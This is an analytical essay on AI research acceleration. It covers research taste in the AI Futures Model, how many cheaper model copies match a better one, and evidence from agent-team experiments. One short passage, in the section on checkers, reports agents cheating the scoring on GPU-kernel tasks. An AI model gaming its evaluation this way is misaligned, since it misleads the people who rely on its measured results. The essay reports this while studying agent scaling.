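Cunningham and colleagues include quality, but as a form of labour. They define the amount of AI labour as C^γ × K, where K is inference compute and C is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, based on 2023 research on trading training compute for inference compute. At those values, one more ECI point is equivalent to 16% to 35% more copies. Ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points, which is equivalent to roughly 9 to 90 times as many copies.

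But those extra copies are useful only to the extent that AI labour matters to research. In this framework, one ECI point raises total research effort by γ times the share of research spending that goes to inference. Self-sustaining acceleration would require a gain of about 15% per point. To reach that, the company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers even at the high value of γ, and essentially all of it at the low value.

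Surveys of Anthropic's engineers imply a gain of at most about 9% per point so far. If that is right and γ is no higher than 0.3, extra labour alone could explain the gain only if inference made up at least 30% of research spending. The authors think the surveys overstate the gain. Better models might instead improve research in ways that extra labour doesn't capture. The authors list research taste among the things they still have to model.

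### How the AI Futures Model uses taste

The AI Futures Model first divides the company's computing power in fixed percentages among training, experiments and automated coders. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. The model combines labour across tasks in a way that lets the slowest tasks hold back the total. It then takes the square root of that total (λ = 0.5) to get L, the labour input to experiment throughput.

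Taste comes in at the next step:

research effort = T × X

T is the company's research taste and X its experiment throughput. If taste doubles, the same experiments produce twice the progress. The level of software, S, then grows according to:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

Better software raises effective compute, which makes the next models better at both coding and choosing experiments.

The model measures taste relative to the median human researcher, who has a taste of 1. When the model launched, it assigned a taste of 3.7 to researchers at the threshold of the top 0.1%, who are about 3.1 SDs above the median. It assumes that each additional SD multiplies taste by the same factor, which is therefore 3.7^(1/3.1), or 1.53. AI taste rises by a fixed number of SDs for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so it grows as a power of effective compute.

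The company's taste is the average across its researchers, after AI has replaced everyone whose taste is worse than its own. An average makes sense if every researcher directs an equal share of the experiments. Averaging also means the first AIs with any taste make little difference. An AI with median taste would replace the weaker half of the staff and raise the average by only about 12%. An AI with a taste of 3.7 would replace almost everyone and raise the average to about 3.4 times its original level.

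### When taste alone can accelerate progress

After AI has taken over research, the company's taste is its AI's taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If training compute and throughput stay fixed, taste T grows in proportion to S^m, and the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β). Progress therefore accelerates through taste alone if m is greater than β, which the model's developers call a taste-only singularity.

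In Lifland's median settings at launch, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315, so the condition failed. Doubling taste required about 16 times the effective compute, and each doubling took about 20% longer than the last. The settings were uncertain enough that 38% of the simulations met the condition.

These settings imply that ten times the effective compute improves taste by a factor of 1.8. That is about 1.35 SDs, close to the 1.2 SDs that Greenblatt estimated for general ability. Meeting the condition would take about 1.7 SDs. On its own, Lifland's later increase in the value of top researchers, from 3.7 to 4, raises m only to about 0.26.

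The gain of 1.8 covers only taste. Davidson's corrected check in the debate over x gave 2.2 for quality alone, and Davidson and Houlden's adopted value gives 4.0 with cheaper and faster copies included. Cheaper copies also help in the AI Futures Model by adding coding labour, but their contribution shrinks as throughput approaches its ceiling, so any lasting acceleration without more chips has to come mainly from taste.

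### How many copies a standard deviation of taste replaces

The AI Futures Model doesn't state how much extra headcount would match a given improvement in research taste, but its assumptions imply an answer. The figures below are new approximations based on those assumptions, for the case where experiment compute is fixed and extra copies are no better than the existing ones.

Raising research taste by one standard deviation (SD) makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. In a Cobb-Douglas model, multiplying the number of copies by n speeds up progress by a factor of n^(λw), where w is labour's weight. Matching a t-fold speedup from better taste therefore takes t^(1/(λw)) times as many copies. If λ and w are both 0.5, the exponent is 4, so matching one SD of taste takes about 5 times as many copies, and matching a top researcher's 3.7-fold advantage takes nearly 190 times as many.

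The results of the constant-elasticity form depend heavily on the ceiling. The table uses ceilings at the two ends of the developers' range and at 20, the range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, with λ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.155.

| How labour and experiments combine | Copies that match one SD of taste | Copies that match a taste of 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, λ = 0.6, equal weights (Davidson and Houlden) | 4 times | 78 times |
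| Cobb-Douglas, λ = 0.5, equal weights | 5 times | 190 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent of 0.21 (middle of METR's range) | 7 times | 510 times |
| Constant elasticity, ceiling of 201 | 5 times | 170 times |
| Constant elasticity, ceiling of 20 | 11 times | 6,600 times |
| Constant elasticity, ceiling of 2 | 280,000 times | No number is enough |

Most of the assumptions about the effect of one standard deviation of research taste are within a factor of three of each other. Assumptions about the gap between a median and a top researcher vary far more. If unlimited labour could only double throughput, no number of median researchers could match a team with a taste multiplier of 3.7.

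With a ceiling, the exchange rate also rises as the workforce grows. At a ceiling of 20, the first SD is worth 11 times as many copies, but a company that already had 100 times its original coding workforce would need another 23 times as many to match one more SD. A single value of x can't represent this because it fixes how many copies a given improvement is worth.

These figures probably understate what headcount can do in one respect. Lifland expects companies with plenty of AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. The model leaves out this shift, which is one reason Lifland forecasts faster progress after full coding automation than the model predicts.

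### Objections to the taste multiplier

One reader thought averaging undervalues research leaders. The top 0.3% of a company's researchers contribute only about 1% of its taste in the model, but in practice they may set the direction for everyone else. The developers agreed that another way of combining people's taste might be better, but said they had run out of time to change it. An accurate version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI controls, and also allow for humans and AIs noticing different things, which the model leaves out.

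If leaders do set the direction, a company already gets more from its best people than the average suggests, so replacing its median researchers with better AIs would help less than the model predicts. But an AI with better taste than the leaders could improve every experiment at once.

The same reader questioned whether the scale holds far above the human range. At 9 SDs above the median, the scale gives a taste of roughly 50, and nobody knows whether such a researcher would find ideas 50 times as good. The developers replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, so growth slows as AI approaches it. Within the human range, they pointed to a survey of 12 people that supports a roughly constant gain per SD. The reader also doubted that the throughput formula holds at such extremes, because a superhuman researcher might learn to get the same information from much smaller experiments.

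Another commenter argued that taste depends on experiments, because researchers acquire it by seeing which experiments work, and it goes out of date as research moves into unfamiliar territory. A shortage of experiments would then slow the growth of taste as well as reduce throughput. In the AI Futures Model, AI taste depends only on effective compute, so the model can't represent this effect.

METR leaves research taste out of its model. It treats the early stages of taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding, and ignores the later stages. It warns that its forecast may therefore be too slow if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

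The reader also asked why the model fixed the compute shares instead of choosing the best split, since a company could move chips from automated coders to experiments whenever coding labour became abundant. One developer answered that the team had put other work first because it expected the split to affect the results less. It was also unclear what "best" would mean. A company that wanted the highest effective compute at the end of the year should use all its compute for experiments at first, then switch entirely to training, so the answer would depend on an arbitrary deadline. Optimising the split could also make the model's equations harder to solve.

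Tadepalli likewise leaves the division of compute among all its uses to future research. As a simpler check, the AI Futures Model's developer proposed calculating how many extra chips for experiments would make up for taking one chip from the automated coders. If the split were ideal, the answer would always be one. The developer had not yet run the calculation but bet that the model would fail the check.

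## When many copies of a cheaper model beat a few of the frontier model

For a fixed inference budget, a cheaper model provides more copies and higher speed, while the frontier model makes better use of each token and experiment. Greenblatt's labour formula gives the value of the extra copies and speed, and Davidson's estimates of what extra training compute is worth give the value of the better model. This section combines the two to work out when the cheaper model wins. The resulting rule and worked cases are new calculations.

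### The break-even rule

Suppose the cheaper model costs 1/k as much per token as the frontier model. The budget then pays for k times as much thinking in total. The cheaper model also runs faster, by the cube root of the saving in Greenblatt's estimate. Substituting both into the formula for research labour, V^λ × s^(1−λ), multiplies labour by:

k^λ × k^((1−λ)/3) = k^(2λ/3 + 1/3)

At k = 10, a budget that supports 1,000 frontier copies at 50 tokens a second would support about 4,600 copies of the cheaper model at 108 tokens a second. Labour rises 6.3-fold if λ is 0.7 and 4.0-fold if λ is 0.4.

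The cube root may understate how much faster the cheaper model is. With the square root that Erdil found for top speeds, labour would rise 7.1-fold or 5.0-fold. If the cheaper model were no faster, labour would rise 5.0-fold or 2.5-fold.

The rule also assumes that:

- the price per token is proportional to the computing power needed to run the model
- λ is the same for both models and at every headcount
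- the cheaper model can do all the same work, only less well
- the amount of experiment compute stays the same

### Why it matters what quality multiplies

If quality multiplies labour only, the frontier model has to be 6.3 or 4.0 times as productive per token to break even. That assumption would be roughly right if the frontier model's only advantage were in writing and debugging code.

If quality multiplies all progress, as research taste does in the AI Futures Model, the threshold is much lower. Progress depends on both labour and experiments, and extra copies add only labour. With a weight of 0.5 on labour, a 6.3-fold increase in labour makes progress 2.5 times as fast, and a 4.0-fold increase makes it 2.0 times as fast. The frontier model therefore needs to make only 2.5 or 2.0 times as much progress with the same labour and experiments.

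| Frontier model's price per token | Break-even if quality multiplies labour (λ = 0.7 / 0.4) | Break-even if quality multiplies all progress (λ = 0.7 / 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times higher | 2.4 / 1.9 times better | 1.6 / 1.4 times better |
| 10 times higher | 6.3 / 4.0 times better | 2.5 / 2.0 times better |
| 100 times higher | 40 / 16 times better | 6.3 / 4.0 times better |

At a tenfold price difference, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.4 cuts the threshold by a factor of 1.6. Assuming that quality applies to all progress rather than only to labour cuts it by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5. Two forecasters who agree on λ can therefore still disagree about which model to run. For example, at λ = 0.7, a frontier model with a fourfold advantage loses if the advantage applies only to labour, but wins easily if it applies to all progress.

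Real models probably differ in both ways. If the frontier model has t times the taste and is q times as productive at everything else, it wins when:

t × q^w > k^(w(2λ/3 + 1/3))

Here w is labour's weight. Suppose the frontier model is twice as productive at coding and one standard deviation better in taste, which is worth a factor of 1.53. Together these two advantages make progress 2.2 times as fast, which is enough at λ = 0.4 but not at 0.7.

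A smaller weight on labour favours the frontier model. At w = 0.25, the thresholds for all-round quality fall to 1.6 and 1.4. A low enough cap on experiment throughput could make the price irrelevant.

### How much ability the cheaper model gives up

The gap in quality depends on how the company made the cheaper model. If training data grows in proportion to model size, as Davidson reasoned in 2023, a model ten times bigger might need 100 times the training compute. By the same rule, a model that is ten times cheaper to run was trained with a hundredth of the compute.

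Davidson gives two figures, 4 and 2.2, for the value of ten times the effective compute. Both refer to the pace of all progress, so they should be compared with the thresholds of 2.5 and 2.0. A hundredfold gap in training compute is two tenfold gaps, so each figure applies twice, and the cheaper model slows progress 16-fold or 4.8-fold. Its extra labour recovers at most 2.5-fold, so progress is faster with the frontier model under either figure.

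Companies can narrow the gap through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. If this makes the cheaper model as capable as one trained with only ten times less effective compute than the frontier model, the loss is 4-fold or 2.2-fold.

| Gap in effective training compute | Value of ten times the compute | Loss from lower quality | Frontier model's net advantage (λ = 0.7 / 0.4) |
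|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 | 16-fold | 6.3 / 7.9 times |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 4.8-fold | 1.9 / 2.4 times |
| 10 times | 4 | 4-fold | 1.6 / 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 2.2-fold | 0.9 / 1.1 times |

With distillation, the frontier model keeps a clear advantage at the higher figure. At the lower figure, the two models are nearly equal, and which one comes out ahead depends on λ. A model that costs a tenth as much per token comes out ahead if its training gap is smaller than about 3 to 5 times at the higher figure, or about 8 to 15 times at the lower one.

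The figure of 4 includes gains from making copies cheaper and faster as well as better, so the table overstates the frontier model's advantage unless the company uses the whole gain to improve quality.

Without distillation, the rule also unrealistically implies that a company should spend its whole inference budget on the largest model it could train, even if it could afford only one copy. This is because the gain from cheaper tokens and the loss from lower quality are both fixed powers of the price ratio, so whichever is larger at k = 10 is larger at every k. In practice, the training budget limits this choice. A single copy also could not keep hundreds of experiments going, so the value of extra labour must rise steeply at very low headcounts. The rule is therefore more reliable for comparing two models that could each staff a whole research programme.

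### Replacing training compute with running compute

A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by thinking for longer, or by producing many answers and selecting the best. Davidson's 2023 forecasting model allows for this, so a company with enough inference compute can reach full automation before training an AI that would ordinarily be capable enough. The forecast's median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, which it extends. Davidson attributes the earlier date to this use of inference compute, higher spending on training, and faster research as AI takes over some of the work.

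*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of a draft of the report, disagrees with Davidson about how far the substitution can go. According to the review, Davidson thought that experiments supported it for at least a few orders of magnitude and that theory suggested it could continue almost indefinitely. The reviewer's theoretical analysis put the limit at about three orders of magnitude. The draft had the substitution switched off, and the reviewer urged Davidson to turn it on because the results were so sensitive to it.

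Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the whole economy, has an explicit formula:

ability = training compute × ι^(1/m)

The multiplier ι is how many times the usual compute the model uses at run time, and m is how many orders of magnitude of run-time compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The default for m is 2, with a range of 1 to 4. At the default, a model trained with 10^30 operations and run with 100 times the usual compute performs like one trained with 10^31.

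The default cap on ι is 100,000, with a range from 1,000 to 10 million. At m = 2, this lets running compute make up for at most a 316-fold shortfall in training. One of the cap's five OOMs comes from reversing "overtraining", in which developers train a small model for unusually long to reduce the compute needed to run it. A model with an ordinary training run therefore has about four OOMs available, just enough to close a hundredfold training gap. On tasks beyond that limit, only a larger training run helps.

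The default m happens to equal x, Davidson and Houlden's exchange rate. But *GATE* sets a cap of five orders of magnitude of running compute, which x doesn't have.

The formula also gives a second way to compare a frontier model with a cheap one, by the cost of doing the same difficult task. If the cheap model has G times less training compute, it needs G^m times its usual running compute to match the frontier model. Its cost relative to the frontier model's is therefore G^m / k:

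| Gap in training compute (G), for a model ten times cheaper per token | Relative cost at m = 1 | Relative cost at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 1 | 10 |
| 100 times | 10 | 1,000 |

A weaker model is thus a poor substitute on tasks it can't do at its normal running cost, unless the training gap is small. On tasks it can already do, it cuts the running cost by the full factor of ten.

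Overtraining instead keeps the frontier model's ability and cuts the compute needed to run it by a factor of ten, but multiplies training compute by 3.2 at m = 2 and by 10 at m = 1. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, training runs use 20% of the company's compute and automated researchers use 6%. Multiplying training compute by 3.2 would take another 43% of the company's total, more than the 35% Dean assigns to experiments, which is too much if the only benefit is reducing the compute needed to run the researchers.

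Using a cheaper model saves much more money if the same model also serves customers and generates training data. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that companies should spend roughly equal amounts of computing power on training models and running them. A company that spends far more on running its models should therefore train smaller models for longer, which would also make its automated researchers cheaper.

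### Gaps between models in late 2026

Price per token is a poor guide to ability. GPT-6 Astra costs a quarter more per output token than Claude Fable 5.2. But *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional.

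Fable 5.2 ran at a high effort setting in that test, so it may have used more tokens per project. Even so, the result is a reason not to estimate both k and the gap in quality from the same price list. A score twice as high also doesn't mean that two copies of the weaker model can do the work of one copy of the stronger, because extra copies don't help with any projects that the weaker model fails every time.

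Cost per task is a better measure because it includes the number of tokens a model needs. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. By the break-even rule, a saving of that size is equivalent to 3.1 to 4.6 times as much labour, or progress 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. If OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, it would be a better choice than Sol only if it made research progress at least 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra would.

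Model speeds differ less than prices. The leading models that Epoch AI checked in May all had speeds within a factor of two of one another. A company choosing among such models would mainly get more copies from a lower price, which makes λ more important.

Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that a year of AI progress is worth about 15 times the effective compute. A model one year behind would therefore slow research 5.1-fold at Davidson's higher figure and 2.5-fold at the lower one. To compensate, it would have to be between 10 and 230 times cheaper per token, depending on λ and on which figure is right.

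### How long a frontier premium lasts

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For some scores, the cost has fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

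If prices fall 13-fold a year, an ability that costs ten times too much today becomes affordable in about 11 months. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that token prices fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on a harder set, AIME 2024. At these rates, a tenfold premium could last from four months to two years.

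The same trend gives a rough test of whether a company should use last year's level of ability at this year's price. Suppose frontier prices stay constant, so matching last year's frontier model costs a thirteenth as much as using the current one. The extra labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast at λ = 0.7 and 2.2 times as fast at λ = 0.4, but being a year behind slows progress by a factor of 5.1 or 2.5. Using the older level of ability gives faster progress only if λ is 0.7 and Davidson's lower figure is right, and the gain is then about 10%.

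This test probably makes the cheaper model look better than it is. Part of the fall in prices comes from better chips and thinner profit margins, which would also lower the cost of running a frontier model inside the company. Small models may also match older ones on benchmarks without matching them in open-ended research.

Automated research would make the premium disappear even sooner. If software progress became eight times as fast, as in Forethought's central estimate, and costs also fell eight times as fast, a tenfold premium would last about six weeks. The time needed to train a replacement would probably make it last longer. By then the frontier would also have advanced, so the company would face the same choice with a new pair of models.

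### Mixing models

It may be best to run both kinds of model. Greenblatt chose a single kind of copy for simplicity, but writes in an essay for Redwood Research that a company would in practice run at least a large number of weaker, cheaper and faster models. Some work gains little from intelligence, and short training runs favour smaller models, which are also reasons not to put every gain into quality. Greenblatt adds that a company can carry out several training runs to get models at several points on the tradeoff. Suppose half of a frontier model's tokens go to routine work that a model ten times cheaper does equally well. Moving that work to the cheaper model cuts the total bill by 45%, so the same budget pays for 1.8 times as much of both kinds of work.

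Tasks vary enormously in how much computing power they need. In *GATE*, replacing a worker takes 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks in the economy and 10^24 for the hardest. The low figure comes from early software for recognising printed characters and the high one from estimates of the human brain's computing power. Tasks within AI research surely span a narrower range, but a company that used one model for everything would still overpay for the easy ones. Dean assumed that monitoring would go to a model about ten times cheaper than the main models. It would check roughly half of what they read and write, adding only about 5% to the cost of running them.

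Research taste is another reason to mix models. Experiments are scarce, so choosing them takes much less labour than preparing and running them. Suppose a company spends a tenth of its inference budget on frontier copies that choose the experiments and interpret the results, and the rest on a model ten times cheaper that does everything else. If the cheaper model does that work equally well, labour is still 5.9 times as high as with frontier copies alone at λ = 0.7, and 3.8 times as high at λ = 0.4. Progress is 2.4 and 2.0 times as fast, respectively, with no loss of taste. Even if the cheaper copies are only half as productive, progress is 1.7 and 1.4 times as fast.

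The tenth is a guess, and the calculation assumes that a company can separate choosing experiments from carrying them out. Human researchers often find their next idea while debugging the last one. If AI researchers work the same way, a company that hands the debugging to a weaker model would also lose some of its best ideas.

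## What experiments and surveys show about quality and headcount

Forecasters have mostly guessed the value of λ and how much better a frontier model is at research than a cheap one. Tests of large groups of AI agents on long tasks now provide some evidence, but nearly all of it comes from tasks whose results a program can score.

### Many attempts by a small model

The simplest way to use extra copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. Andy Jones made an early measurement of what this kind of effort can replace in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He found that a program for the board game Hex could play equally well with a tenth of the training compute if it used about 15 times as much compute during the game. In *GATE*'s formula, that is an m of about 1.2, so running compute substituted better for training compute than *GATE* assumes by default.

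*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on real software bugs. An open model fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt. Given 250 attempts, it fixed 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Automated tests identified the working fixes. On mathematics problems without such tests, methods for picking the right answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

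Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran a much larger test on 12 tasks. Each agent had 12 hours on most of them. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. On each task they ran about 100 separate copies and about ten teams of ten. Team members could post results to a shared forum, but nobody assigned them work. The table shows six of the tasks. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out part of a model's arithmetic on a chip.

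| Task and unit | One copy | Best of 10 copies | Best of 100 copies | Average team of ten | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a graph classifier (points) | 52.1 | 69.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Balancing a model's load across chips (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Choosing which data to label (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPU kernel for an attention layer (calls per millisecond) | 7.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
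| GPU kernels for a vision model (speedup) | 3.6 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Formal mathematical proofs (% completed) | 3.5 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |

Adding more separate copies soon brought little further improvement. Across the 12 tasks, 20 copies achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 did. Most of this pattern is statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it. Raising a model's average score by one standard deviation therefore improves the best of ten attempts as much as making ten times as many attempts would. Starting from 100 attempts, matching that improvement would take more than 25 times as many. These standard deviations measure variation between one model's runs, so they aren't comparable with the human ones in Greenblatt's scale.

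The same study compared the small model with a frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol, at equal cost. Ten copies of the small model cost about as much as one or two frontier agents. On four of eight tasks, teams of small models beat five frontier agents at the same price. The frontier model scored high, but its runs were so similar that repeating them gained little.

The small model's success depended on teamwork. On the proof task, one frontier agent outscored a typical team of ten small copies, and that team outscored the best of 100 separate copies, which would have cost about as much as six frontier agents. But eight teams, which together cost as much as five frontier agents, completed 52.0% of the proofs, against 47.9% for the frontier agents. The comparison favours the small model because Wang and colleagues priced it by the chip time it used and GPT-5.6-sol by what OpenAI charges, which includes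 a profit margin.

Some gaps in ability were too wide for any of these arrangements to close. On a cybersecurity task scored from 0 to 16, the best of ten small-model teams reached 7. When Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, separate copies and teams both reached 16. This fits *GATE*'s assumption that compute for running models can replace compute for training them only up to a limit.

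Systems built for discovery have produced similar results. AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, generates many variants of a program, scores them and builds on the best. It uses a small, fast model to produce many suggestions and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. When its developers used only a small model, the system did worse on both of the mathematical problems they tested.

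Few studies vary both the model and the way it searches, partly because the experiments are expensive. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested four models with five search methods on reproducing 19 successive speed records for training a small language model. The 6,840 runs averaged about ten hours each. The models struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints.

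### Why a reliable checker decides the outcome

Suppose a small model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and a frontier model that costs 20 times as much per attempt solves it in 20%. The same budget buys 200 small-model attempts or 10 frontier attempts. With a perfect checker, the small model is the better choice because it produces at least one right answer 98% of the time, compared with 89% for the frontier model.

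Suppose the checker also accepts 5% of wrong answers, and the company picks one accepted answer at random. The small model's 200 attempts yield about four right answers and ten wrong ones that pass, so the company picks a right answer only 29% of the time, compared with 78% for the frontier model. More attempts by the small model wouldn't help, since they would add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

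Results in some parts of AI research are easy to check. A company can time a new GPU kernel in seconds and confirm that its output is correct. A trial training run is a less reliable check because results vary by chance, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. A company may have no way to check its choice of research direction until the work is done.

Agents also find flaws in the checkers. Wang and colleagues had to exclude runs that cheated the scoring on two kernel tasks. When more copies are searching for a high score, at least one is more likely to find such a trick.

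Scoring agents' work can also take more hardware than running the model. One team of 100 agents working on the attention kernel used 40 Nvidia H200 chips to run the model and 100 H100s to score its work. Each agent kept its scoring chip for the whole run, so much of that capacity was probably idle. Still, the example shows how adding agents can increase the demand for experiment compute.

Early ratings of research ideas can mislead. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si and colleagues, 2024), specialists in language processing rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers rated the results, scores fell far more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. A company that generated thousands of ideas and kept those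 with the best first reviews would therefore be selecting partly for ideas that only sounded good.

A more direct test of research taste is to predict which of two ideas will perform better before running the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a version of GPT-4.1 trained for this task and given access to related papers chose correctly 64% of the time on language-processing ideas. Human experts were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model without the special training, also did no better than guessing on the full set of ideas. This narrow kind of taste seems to depend on specific training as well as general ability, whereas the AI Futures Model ties taste to effective compute alone.

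Adding agents does not replace a checker. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) used one to seven agents to look for gaps in existing research and kept the gaps on which they agreed. With more agents, the number of gaps kept fell from 6.2 to 3.9 per task. The best gap scored 4.1 with one agent and 4.0 with seven.

### What teams of agents imply about λ

A team's results may level off because agents duplicate work, which lowers λ, or because easy improvements run out, which does not. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter must measure what one agent could do with more time. If ten agents get as far in one hour as one agent gets in five, ten times the headcount has the same effect as five times the speed, and λ is 0.7. The fixed-time experiment that Trammell proposes would measure λ directly if it also included single agents with longer to work.

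By this standard, the poor returns from 100 separate copies are not evidence of a low λ. One copy running 100 times as fast could make the same 100 attempts in sequence and keep the best, and its returns would level off in the same way. The fast copy has an advantage because it can learn from each attempt before starting the next. Copies in a team can also learn from one another's attempts, which separate copies can't do.

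On eight of the 12 tasks, an average team of ten beat the best of ten separate copies. On the attention kernel, an average team of ten beat the best of 100 separate copies. Good ideas were still available on that task, so the separate copies had levelled off because they kept repeating the same work.

Wang and colleagues ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks. On all four, teams of 100 scored lower on average than teams of 64. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Forum posts suggest that agents copied good solutions too readily. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

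The largest team sizes had only one or two runs. The forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts for teams of 64 and 100, so a better index might raise the useful team size. Such an index would be an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology.

The study has one direct comparison of extra copies with extra time, on the graph classifier. Single agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after 12. The better of two separate agents averaged 57.6 after six hours, and a team of two averaged 57.4. Doubling the headcount raised scores far more than doubling the time did, which would put λ above 1.

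That result probably reflects poor use of time. An agent could spend its second six hours on a fresh attempt and match two separate agents, which would make λ equal to 1. The agents instead continued their first attempts. A model that thinks twice as fast might get stuck in the same way, but sooner. The formula L = N^λ × s, which counts speed in full, would then overstate the value of fast copies.

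*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports similar plateaus in long sessions. When each agent in a communicating team made thirty more proposals, the team's result improved by only 1.4%. On one programming task, a team that periodically cleared its agents' sessions finished 15% ahead of agents working in parallel.

In another of the paper's tasks, which is close to real AI research, agents try to improve the training of nanochat, a small open language model. Running four agents in parallel did not improve the results on this task, although it raised the average best score on a programming contest by 21%. If one agent given four times as long would have made progress on nanochat, λ was close to zero in that test. If that agent would also have made no progress, λ can't be estimated from the result.

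The number of experiments that can run at once also limits useful headcount. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested agent teams on tasks that included small training runs, and recommends using only as many agents as it takes to keep the available experiment compute busy. Nine agents were not always best, although on a SARS-CoV-2 spike protein task, every team size tested, up to nine, beat a single agent.

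Adding agents has helped at much larger scales when the work divides easily. In *Agensh* (2026), teams had six hours to rebuild existing software so that it passed a set of tests. The average pass rate across five programs rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one program, pandoc, the pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

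If the pass rate were proportional to research labour, the gain from using 128 agents instead of one would imply a λ of only 0.08. The true value is probably higher because the remaining tests are likely to be harder. To match what 128 agents did in six hours, one agent would need about 68 hours if λ is 0.5 and about 16 hours if λ is 0.2. Running one agent for up to 68 hours would show which value is closer.

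*AIRA_2* (2026) comes closest to providing what a forecaster needs, because it fits one formula to both the number of agents and the time they have. Performance on its AI research tasks depends on a single quantity:

g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

N is the number of agents, t is the elapsed time, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. λ is the percentage by which g rises when N increases by 1%, divided by the percentage by which it rises when t increases by 1%:

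λ = [βN / ((βN + 1) ln(βN + 1))] ÷ [γt / ((γt + 1) ln(γt + 1))]

If βN and γt are both 10, for example, λ is 1. With 100 times as many agents and the same time, λ falls to 0.38. This derivation is new and treats time as equivalent to speed, although running a model faster would not shorten its experiments. The developers also chose a formula with diminishing returns to each input, so the fall in λ is partly built into the formula. The result still supports the suspicion that a value of λ suited to small teams is too high for hundreds of thousands of copies.

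The way agents share work can matter as much as their number. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) gave agents specialised roles and let them share what they learned while writing GPU kernels. Their kernels had 1.9% to 27.5% lower latency than those of agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% lower latency than those of agents that shared what they learned but had no specialised roles. Because 33.9% is more than 27.5%, sharing without roles must have produced a slower kernel than working independently in at least one case.

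Wang and colleagues found that a manager made their teams worse. Workers had to wait for the manager and never heard from each other. On a task to locate groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. This finding is compatible with *AReaL-RSI*, which combined its roles with sharing among agents. Together, the two studies make it hard to treat λ as a fixed property of AI research, because the same model and headcount can give very different results.

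### Surveys and studies of human researchers

Evidence about human researchers covers some of what the agent experiments leave out, because people regularly work on problems that no program can score. This evidence consists mainly of opinions and rough measures of output.

The *AI 2027* survey estimated that a staff of top researchers would make an all-median company 6.25 times faster and a real company 2.5 times faster. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 on headcount, the all-median company would need about 450 times as many median researchers to get the same 6.25-fold speedup.

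Dividing 6.25 by 2.5 implies that a real company already progresses 2.5 times as fast as one made up only of median researchers. The averaging in the AI Futures Model gives a much smaller advantage, with a company's average taste only about 1.09 times that of its median researcher at the launch settings. Part of the difference may arise because the survey covered all research ability, while the model's figure covers only taste. But the survey answers support the objection that averaging undervalues the few people who set a company's direction.

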